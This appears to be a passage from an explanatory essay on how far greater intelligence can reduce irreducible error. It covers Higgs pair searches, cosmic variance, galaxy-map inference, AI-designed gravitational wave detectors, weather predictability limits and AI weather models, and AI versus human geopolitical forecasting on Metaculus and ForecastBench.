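For newer collisions, CMS reported an expected limit more than twice as good as earlier ones for the same amount of data, at least where the detector can separate all four jets. That is equivalent to having over four times as much data, but part of the improvement came from better selection of which collisions to keep. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and CMS can store only a few thousand events a second. A fast automatic system called the trigger selects which ones to save. The older trigger was bad at recognising bottom-quark jets and so lost many possible Higgs pairs. Intelligence is more valuable at this stage than in later analysis because nobody can recover a discarded event.

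### How much more analysis could find

ATLAS's photon search allows a rough estimate of how far better analysis could improve the measurement. If the Standard Model is right, the expected error on the rate of Higgs pairs is about 115% of the rate itself. A perfect analysis would pick out the five true pairs and reject every other event, but the count would still fluctuate by √5, so the error would be about 45%. Perfect analysis of the selected events could therefore reduce the error by a factor of about 2.6, as much as collecting between six and seven times as much data would.

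This ceiling is too high in one way, because some background events look exactly like a Higgs pair in everything the detector measures, and even a perfect classifier could only give the odds for such an event. The ceiling is too low in another way, because the first selection keeps only about 17% of the pairs. A better program might recover some of the pairs that the selection loses by failing to identify bottom-quark jets, but not those whose photons miss the part of the detector that measures photons well.

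Others think the room for improvement is much larger in some channels. Physicists usually group particles into jets before analysing them, which discards some detail. In the abstract of a talk, Wang (2026), a physicist at Peking University, reports that a network given all the particles in an event makes the search for four bottom quarks more than five times as sensitive. If that holds up in real collisions, it would be equivalent to collecting over 25 times as much data. ATLAS and CMS have published much smaller improvements.

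Even so, nobody has yet observed Higgs pairs. The tau search at ATLAS found an excess of 2.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 200 tries. Particle physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. The expected significance was only 1.2, so much of the excess may be luck. ATLAS's photon search found 0.8 standard deviations where it expected 1.0. *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (2026), a joint analysis of data from before 2019, found 1.1. *Search for nonresonant HH production in the bbττ final state* (CMS Collaboration, August 2026) could only rule out rates above four times the prediction.

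Without better methods, ATLAS would need about 17 times as much data to raise the expected significance of its tau search from 1.2 to 5 standard deviations. CMS says its tau search is still limited by the amount of data, despite new triggers and machine learning. An LHC upgrade due to start around 2030 should eventually provide about six times the current sample. Physicists can also combine several kinds of decay and results from both detectors, so neither experiment has to reach five standard deviations in one channel.

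The *k*-squared rule will become less accurate as the samples grow, because more collisions don't remove every source of error. In ATLAS's tau search, random fluctuations are still the largest source, but the next largest comes from theory. Physicists can't yet calculate the Standard Model's rate for Higgs pairs very precisely, which makes any comparison between the measured rate and the prediction less precise. Better calculation could reduce this error without more collisions.

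### Cosmic variance

Astronomers face a harder limit with the cosmic microwave background, the faint light left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Some patches of it are very slightly warmer than others. Cosmologists sort these differences by size into multipoles, numbered *l*, where patterns at multipole *l* are about 180°/*l* across. The broadest patterns they use to test theories have *l* = 2.

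There are 2*l* + 1 independent patterns at each multipole. Cosmological theory doesn't predict how strong each one is. It treats the strengths as random draws from a bell curve with an average of zero, and predicts only the variance of that curve, which cosmologists call the power at multipole *l*. To test the theory, they square the 2*l* + 1 measured strengths and take the average. The square of one such draw has a standard deviation √2 times its mean, and averaging 2*l* + 1 of them divides this by √(2*l* + 1). The relative error on the power is therefore

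√(2/(2*l* + 1))

Cosmic variance, the uncertainty that comes from having only one universe to observe, is 63% at *l* = 2, 18% at *l* = 30 and 3% at *l* = 1000, even with a perfect telescope and a perfect analysis. The problem at *l* = 2 is like estimating how much heights vary in a country after measuring only five people.

A pollster in this position would survey more people, but cosmologists have only one sky. The background light reaching us now came from a thin spherical shell centred on us, about 45 billion light years away by today's distances. Observers in very distant galaxies would see different shells with different patterns, but we can't get their maps. Moving a telescope to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would shift the shell by less than a ten-thousandth of its radius. Waiting doesn't help much either, because light from a substantially different shell would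 take billions of years to arrive.

Human measurements have already reached this limit over a wide range of angular scales. The European satellite Planck, which observed the sky from 2009 to 2013, measured the temperature differences so well that cosmic variance is its main source of error up to a multipole of about 1600. The measured power at *l* = 2 is well below what the standard theory predicts, and cosmologists have argued for years about whether this is a coincidence. A superintelligence with the same temperature map would have to estimate that power from the same five numbers.

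Cosmic variance is a much smaller problem when a theory connects many multipoles. If the only unknown were the overall strength of the fluctuations, cosmologists could use all of the roughly 2.6 million patterns up to *l* = 1600, and the error on the power would be about 0.09%. Researchers may also find other sources of data. In 1997 Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb proposed studying background light that scatters off hot gas in distant galaxy clusters, because its polarisation depends on the *l* = 2 pattern as seen from the cluster. This would give some information about other shells, but it requires new and very difficult measurements.

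### What ordinary statistics miss in galaxy maps

The fluctuations in the early universe followed a bell curve very closely. For a pattern of that kind, the power at each multipole contains all the information about the theory, so cosmologists could reach the ceiling with a fairly simple statistic. Gravity has since pulled matter into clumps and filaments whose shapes contain information that the power leaves out, so a clever analyst has more to find in maps of galaxies.

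Cosmologists use these maps to estimate σ₈, which measures how unevenly matter is spread over distances of tens of millions of light years. They can't measure it directly, because most matter is dark. Strong clustering of galaxies could mean that matter is very clumpy or that galaxies form mostly in the densest places, and the simplest statistics can't distinguish between the two. But gravity moves galaxies and dark matter along the same paths, and how far they have moved depends on how clumpy the matter is.

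The usual analysis reduces a map to two sets of numbers, the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which describe how galaxies cluster in pairs and in triplets. *How much information can be extracted from galaxy clustering* (Nguyen, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole map instead, a method called field-level inference. Its program picks a density for the early universe at every point of a three-dimensional grid, calculates how gravity would have changed this starting state, compares the result with the map, and adjusts the densities. Many rounds of this produce a large collection of starting states that fit the map, each with a value of σ₈.

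They tested both methods on simulated halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, using the same data, level of detail and model of how structure grows. In the main test, the error on σ₈ fell from 20.0% with the usual statistics to 5.7% with the whole map. When the analysis included slightly finer detail, the error fell from 17.0% to 3.3%. By the *k*-squared rule, these reductions are equivalent to having about 12 and 27 times as much data. In a second simulation, the error fell by smaller factors of 1.9 and 2.5, equivalent to about four and six times as much data. In every case the true value was within the stated error.

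The gain may be smaller for real galaxies. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance partly from its speed, which distorts the map, and ordinary analyses use this distortion to help separate σ₈ from the way galaxies form. The simulated maps had no such distortion, so the usual statistics had less information to use than they normally would. In an earlier theoretical paper, *On the total cosmological information in galaxy clustering*, Wolk, Carron and Szapudi (2015) also estimated a smaller gain. They calculated that extracting all the information from dense, flat maps of nearby galaxies would roughly halve the errors compared with using the power spectrum alone.

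Experts also disagree about where the extra information comes from. Earlier work found that field-level inference is equivalent to using the power spectrum and bispectrum together, but Nguyen and colleagues reply that this holds only for a simpler approximation than theirs. They also expect errors in the model to be the main difficulty. A program that uses every detail of a map can go wrong if the model gets some of those details wrong, while a cruder statistic might not be affected by those errors.

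Field-level inference is optimal if the model is right, so a more intelligent analyst with the same map and the same model could not do better. Further progress would then require a better understanding of how galaxies form, or a larger or more detailed map. Researchers learned how much the usual statistics were missing only by building the better method, because the old method's error bars did not show it.

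### Designing a better detector

An intelligent agent can also try to improve the instrument itself. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long, and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton. How well the detector works depends on the arrangement of its lasers and mirrors, and people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

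In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had a computer search through these arrangements. The program starts with a large grid of optical parts, including lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. A simulator calculates how much noise the detector would have at the frequencies of interest. To reduce that noise, the program adjusts settings such as how much light a mirror reflects, how powerful a laser is, or how far apart two components are. A mirror that reflects nothing is effectively absent, so changing the settings can also change the layout.

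The search found dozens of detector designs that, in simulation, outperformed LIGO Voyager, a future upgrade planned by human experts. For some kinds of source, the best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that Voyager could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could detect such sources up to about 3.7 times as far away. Voyager would have to run up to 50 times as long to record as many of these events.

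These are predictions from a simulator, and someone still has to build the detectors. Real mirrors have defects, and a complicated layout may be hard to keep aligned. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and LIGO first detected a gravitational wave in 2015. A faster search for designs would have left most of those 21 years unchanged. Turning a design into a detector takes money, vacuum tubes and skilled engineers. These are complementary inputs, meaning things other than intelligence that intelligence needs to produce a result.

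### AI results in theoretical physics

Some questions in physics can be answered without an instrument because they are about what an existing theory implies. As in chess, the hard part is working out the consequences.

One example from 2026 concerns gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Theorists calculate an amplitude, which gives the probability that particles will scatter in a particular way. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. For decades, textbooks have said that in the simplest approximation the amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, except when there are only three gluons. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) attributes the zero amplitude to a factor in the formula that is zero for any real particle.

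This argument can fail when another part of the formula becomes infinite at the same point, because the product of the two need not be zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Andrew Strominger of Harvard and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, shows that this happens when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. OpenAI says the physicists worked out cases with up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions, which its model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified before guessing a formula for any number of gluons. It says another of its models found a proof after about 12 hours.

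The human authors confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard equation for building amplitudes out of smaller ones, and that it behaves correctly when one gluon has almost no energy. These checks are good evidence that the formula is right, though the people who did them also published it. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* now mentions the new results as exceptions to the general rule.

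A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the idea to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Written out in full, the amplitude for five gravitons has 44 terms, but in one region it reduces to a product of three short factors. Finding such simplifications takes patience and an eye for patterns, and experts had overlooked the exceptions for decades, so there was clearly some room for better analysis.

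No collider can test either formula directly. The special alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. With real momenta in our own spacetime, the gluons would all have to travel in exactly the same direction, and the interesting case would not arise. The results are mathematical consequences of the theories, and would remain so even if an experiment showed that the theories were wrong. Unlike the detector designs, they therefore do not need an experiment to confirm them.

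## Weather forecasting and the growth of small errors

Weather forecasting, like the gluon calculations, starts from known equations. These equations describe how the atmosphere changes, but forecasters also have to measure its present state, and they can't do that exactly. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the measurement errors grow until the forecast is no better than the climate average, which is the usual weather for that place and time of year.

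Heninger and Johnson argue that proving a system chaotic is enough to show that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence, because most of the information in the original measurements is lost after a finite time. How much this matters depends on how fast errors grow. Lorenz (1975), a meteorologist who founded much of chaos theory, pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability will decay, but not how fast.

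### How much time better measurement buys

Suppose that an error doubles every *D* days. After *t* days it is 2^(*t*/*D*) times its original size, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the most that people can tolerate. This happens at time

*T* = *D* × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Halving the initial error adds 1 to the logarithm, so it always adds *D* days to the useful forecast.

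In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) estimated *D* from 100 days of forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). He measured how quickly small differences grew between forecasts for the same day that started from different days' measurements. He compared their predictions of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, usually about 5.5 km, which shows where large weather systems are. Small errors in this height doubled in about 2.4 days. Earlier models had given three to five days, and the estimates tended to get shorter as the models became more realistic.

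If the height is initially wrong by 10 metres and forecasters can tolerate an error of 80 metres, the error can double three times, which takes 7.2 days. An initial error of 5 metres would give them 9.6 days, and 2.5 metres would give them 12. A 100-day forecast would require an initial error of about 0.02 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom.

Two forecasts cannot differ by much more than the weather on two randomly chosen days, a difference of about 110 metres in Lorenz's data. Lorenz therefore used an equation in which error growth slows as errors approach this maximum. This lengthens the forecast horizon somewhat, but each halving of a small initial error still adds about 2.4 days.

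Intelligence can reduce the initial error without new instruments. Software estimates the state of the atmosphere by combining a recent forecast with readings from satellites, balloons and aircraft, and better software makes a more accurate estimate. Better models also add less error of their own. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time. They guess this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day has become exponentially harder to predict.

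In 1982, Lorenz thought that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as seven-day forecasts were then, which is about what happened. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, say that ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about ten days, up from about seven 30 years earlier. They call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from the climate average correlate at 0.6 or more with the real ones.

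### Lorenz's finite limit

The formula implies that forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked if they could measure it precisely enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this may be false. Errors in the position of a large storm take days to double, but errors in a thunderstorm can double in hours or minutes, and these errors spread to larger features. He later said the result showed that even if forecasters observed the large features perfectly, uncertainty about the small ones would create errors in the large ones within about a day, as big as those from existing observations.

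A simplified version of the argument uses the atmosphere's energy spectrum, which describes how much energy motions of different sizes contain. If the spectrum is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), where *k* is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, then the time an error takes to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is proportional to *k*^(−(3−*p*)/2). For motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, *p* is roughly 5/3, so halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

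If an error takes two days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, the step before that takes 1.26 days and the one before that 0.79 days, with each step taking 0.63 times as long as the one after it. Infinitely many such steps add up to 2/(1 − 0.63), or about 5.4 days, so an error that starts in a gust of wind of any size could reach the 1,000 km scale within that time. If *p* were 3 or more, the steps would not get shorter at smaller scales, and the total would have no finite limit.

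Lorenz's model of the atmosphere was very simple. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to it is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum, which is typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Other turbulence models have supported his theory, but Zhang and colleagues say it remains unclear how such models relate to the real atmosphere.

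### How far forecasts fall short

Zhang and colleagues looked for the limit of weather prediction in two of the most detailed weather models available. With ECMWF's model, they ran two sets of 20-day forecasts, each with ten forecasts from each of six starting dates. In the first set, the ten starting states differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about them, and in the second by a tenth as much. Forecasts in the first set became as different from one another as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 to 15. A pair of forecasts from an American model with a finer grid gave similar results.

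From these experiments, they estimate that reducing today's initial error by 20% would add about one day of useful forecast, halving it would add two, and reducing it to a tenth would add up to five. If every halving added two days, the tenfold reduction would have added 6.6. Returns to better measurement are therefore even worse than logarithmic. The equation they fitted to the growth of errors explains why:

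dε/d*t* = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and β is the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, even when ε is zero. The last factor only matters once errors are large. Without it, the horizon is

*T* = *D* × log₂((tolerable error + *f*) / (initial error + *f*))

where *f* = β/α. When the initial error is much larger than *f*, this is nearly the same as the earlier formula. When it is much smaller, further improvements hardly matter, and *T* stays finite even if the initial error is zero. Zhang and colleagues calculated that improving on their tenfold reduction might add only hours or minutes.

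The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is shorter for smaller features. It is estimated at under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five days below 400 km and under ten days below 1,000 km. For large midlatitude weather systems, the limit is roughly fifteen days, and forecasters can already predict about ten days ahead. Heninger and Johnson's statement that simulations become useless after about ten days applies to current forecasts, and the limit itself appears to be several days longer.

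These estimates assume that errors grow in the models as they do in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues think that more detailed models might show faster growth, which would make their estimate too optimistic. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the Zhang team's methods and experiments. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) stresses that the extra five days are the most one could hope for, and require both a nearly perfect model and a tenfold better starting state. Other researchers have found limits of about 17 days in the midlatitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

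### What AI models have changed

Most AI weather models contain no physical equations. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast did better than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023 and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained AI models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones and make more accurate forecasts for up to ten days.

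The success of neural networks at weather forecasting surprised many experts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks use a better method of learning that needs vastly less data, because they learn general patterns and can apply what they learned in one region to another.

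AI has so far made forecasts more accurate and able to run on less computing power, but it has not extended them very far. Huawei's Pangu-Weather stayed useful for 9.3 days in tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who used the same 0.6 threshold. This is close to the ten days that Zhang and colleagues gave for ECMWF's conventional model, though the tests were different. AI models also forecast extremes poorly when those extremes are unlike any in their training data. They still depend on conventional forecasting because they are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

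### Starting states chosen in hindsight

One set of experiments, reported in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), seems to break the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They calculated how changing each number in the starting state would change the forecast's error, adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times. They fitted the first two days, then gradually extended the fit to two weeks.

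The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases where Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days, and that fast-growing small errors affect it only weakly.

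But finding these starting states required knowing the weather that followed. GraphCast's starting state contains over ten million adjustable numbers, and in a chaotic system small changes have large effects weeks later, which makes it easier to find a state that fits. In the 32-day experiments, though, there were only 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as numbers to match, so the method wasn't simply storing the answer. The average adjustment also strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

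When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments therefore compensated for GraphCast's mistakes, though Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted information. A forecaster could apply the average adjustment without knowing the future, but it reduced GraphCast's error by only 1% to 2%.

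In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so a better fit does not show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast did about as well as before. This suggests that some adjustments corrected the starting state, but the method still requires knowing how the weather turned out.

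### The missing butterfly effect

Lorenz's argument depends on small errors growing faster than large ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026) tested several AI models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that none reproduced it in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors grew no faster than large ones, and there was no sign of a fundamental limit to forecasts. In others, small errors did grow faster, but only because of numerical noise. Because these models don't properly reproduce the process that is supposed to limit forecasts, they are weak evidence that the atmosphere has no such limit.

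Newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues tested four of them from one starting date in June 2021, and errors spread to larger scales in all four. In three, the differences between forecasts at a scale of 400 km were already near their maximum at the first step, so the test could reveal little about how small errors grow at that scale. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with differences less than a tenth as large, and they grew more slowly than expected.

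Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small and fast motions. They tested this with a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect. Those trained on the full data reproduced something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The networks trained on partial data apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

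Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. It comes in versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. Small errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This may be partly because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to forecast the same period, and each step can add a new error.

The missing effect may not matter much yet for everyday forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated the initial uncertainty in simulations of two winter storms, and suggested that such errors may often be what limits forecasts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the steady supply of small-scale errors also made little difference when the initial error was as large as in today's forecasts. The missing effect would matter more if observations improved, or if someone used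 an AI model to estimate how far ahead the weather could ever be forecast.

### What remains predictable

The two-week limit applies to forecasts of the weather at a particular time and place. Forecasters can give useful probabilities further ahead by running many forecasts from slightly different starting states and counting how often each outcome occurs. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found that forecasts of this kind can beat the climate average for up to about 23 days. Forecasts of large, slowly changing patterns stay useful the longest.

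A season's average weather can be predictable even when individual days are not. Suppose an unusually warm Pacific Ocean raises a region's winter temperature by 1°C, while chaotic weather makes daily temperatures vary by about 3°C. The ocean's effect is hard to see on any one day. But if a 90-day winter contains about 18 independent spells of weather, the random variation in its average is only 3/√18, or about 0.7°C. The warming therefore makes a mild winter considerably more likely. Because the ocean changes slowly, forecasters can sometimes predict this shift months ahead.

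Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might do so better. But the statistics of more difficult systems may change unpredictably over time, or the system may settle into one of several very different kinds of behaviour depending on how it started. Even long-run averages may then be impossible to forecast reliably.

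## Forecasting elections and wars

Political forecasters have no equations like those for the atmosphere, so they can't estimate the limit of prediction by running a model many times and watching small errors grow. They have to infer it from how well people and machines predict real events. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few tasks resemble chess, because the most notable limitation of human abilities is speed and few real tasks require very fast calculation. They also think that in many areas irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

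In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name forecasting and persuasion as two areas where they think human performance is already near the limit of what is possible. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, "and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Simple software can correct poor calibration, so an AI that outperformed humans only by being better calibrated would be weak evidence against their prediction.

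Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves. Much of the error in an election forecast instead comes from not knowing what voters have already decided, since most people have made up their minds by the eve of the vote. Better polls would reduce this error, but a more intelligent forecaster with the existing polls might not.

### The Brier score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 70%:

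- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Let *q* be the probability that the best possible use of the available information would give, and *p* the forecaster's own probability. Over many such questions, her average score will be

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the part she could remove by reasoning better. If *q* is 70%, the first term is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% adds only 0.01. Good forecasters therefore get similar scores, and it takes many questions to tell them apart. Nobody can observe *q*, so a score alone does not show how much of the error was avoidable.

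### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were poor forecasters, and confident pundits were the worst, as Flahavan recounts in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

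In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and called roughly the best 2% "superforecasters". According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters' performance was therefore not the ceiling.

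It is harder to say whether superforecasters themselves are near the limit of possible accuracy. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This could mean that both groups were near the limit. It could also mean that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill helped about equally, in which case someone with both might have done better.

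### AI against a team of professionals

The most convincing comparisons use events that haven't happened yet. Several papers claim that AI matches human crowds or superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known, but *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these results because information about the answers can leak into the test. In one of these papers, a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). However, the developers had statistically adjusted the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

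Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs live tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete against professional forecasters who have done well on the site. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake these professionals by mid-2027. Its analysts combine the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of about ten leading bots, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Each side's score is based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Metaculus published the first four results below and added the fifth after its spring 2026 tournament.

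| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the professionals gave a 70% chance to an event that happened, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 to about 69%. The 2026 comparison covered 99 questions. Even the top of its confidence interval corresponds to the bots giving about 72%, so any advantage they had on questions like these was probably small.

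The bots did better than the professionals on 21 numerical questions (3.5) but worse on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.0), though these samples are small. When Metaculus ranked each bot and professional individually on the same 99 questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how a published series, such as a share price or a count of armed conflicts, will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper describing the benchmark, reported that superforecasters were ahead.

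In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models to break up a question, search for news and produce a joint forecast. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute cautioned that the overall results fit parity better than an AI lead.

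The human forecasts in this comparison combine the answers of superforecasters who did not work together. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, in July 2024, the institute gave each superforecaster 20 random questions from a set of 200 and combined their answers. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is strongest for teams.

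Another difficulty is that forecasters see the market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the market questions, where ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. On the 57 of their questions that had resolved, the 39 superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on its own set of questions. These margins differ by less than 0.005, and the uncertainty in each is several times that.

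Most AI systems did not improve on the market price. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench scores forecasters on an index where always answering 50% gets 50 points. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. Cassi's system may be much better than these models without a price, but its ForecastBench result doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from the traders who set the price.

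### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants competed, each as an individual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, so luck affects the order at the top. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the contest tests forecasts only about four months ahead.

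The scoring also rewards forecasters for how long their predictions are close to the right answer, which helps a machine that can keep checking the news. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen reports in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents, which most human forecasters would have needed a translator and several hours to read.

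This speed has practical value even if AI never becomes more accurate than people. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Where this leaves the prediction

The 2026 results do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The Metaculus tournament comes closest to testing their claim because it compared a group of trained people with a group of bots, and the people finished slightly ahead. The Cup shows that AI can beat skilled individuals over a season, which is easier than beating a group. AI has improved quickly since 2025, but a machine that started well below human level would improve quickly whether the limit on forecasting accuracy was just above the best humans or far above them. Results would differ between these two cases only once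 AI has caught up.

The questions also cover much more than elections and wars. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench includes questions on chess players' ratings and that a Metaculus series included some on podcast rankings. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events, and Prospect magazine gives political revolutions as an example. A few dozen questions a season include very few such events.

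AI may also be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a financial crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such questions. The institute's experts still think AI is behind the top superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

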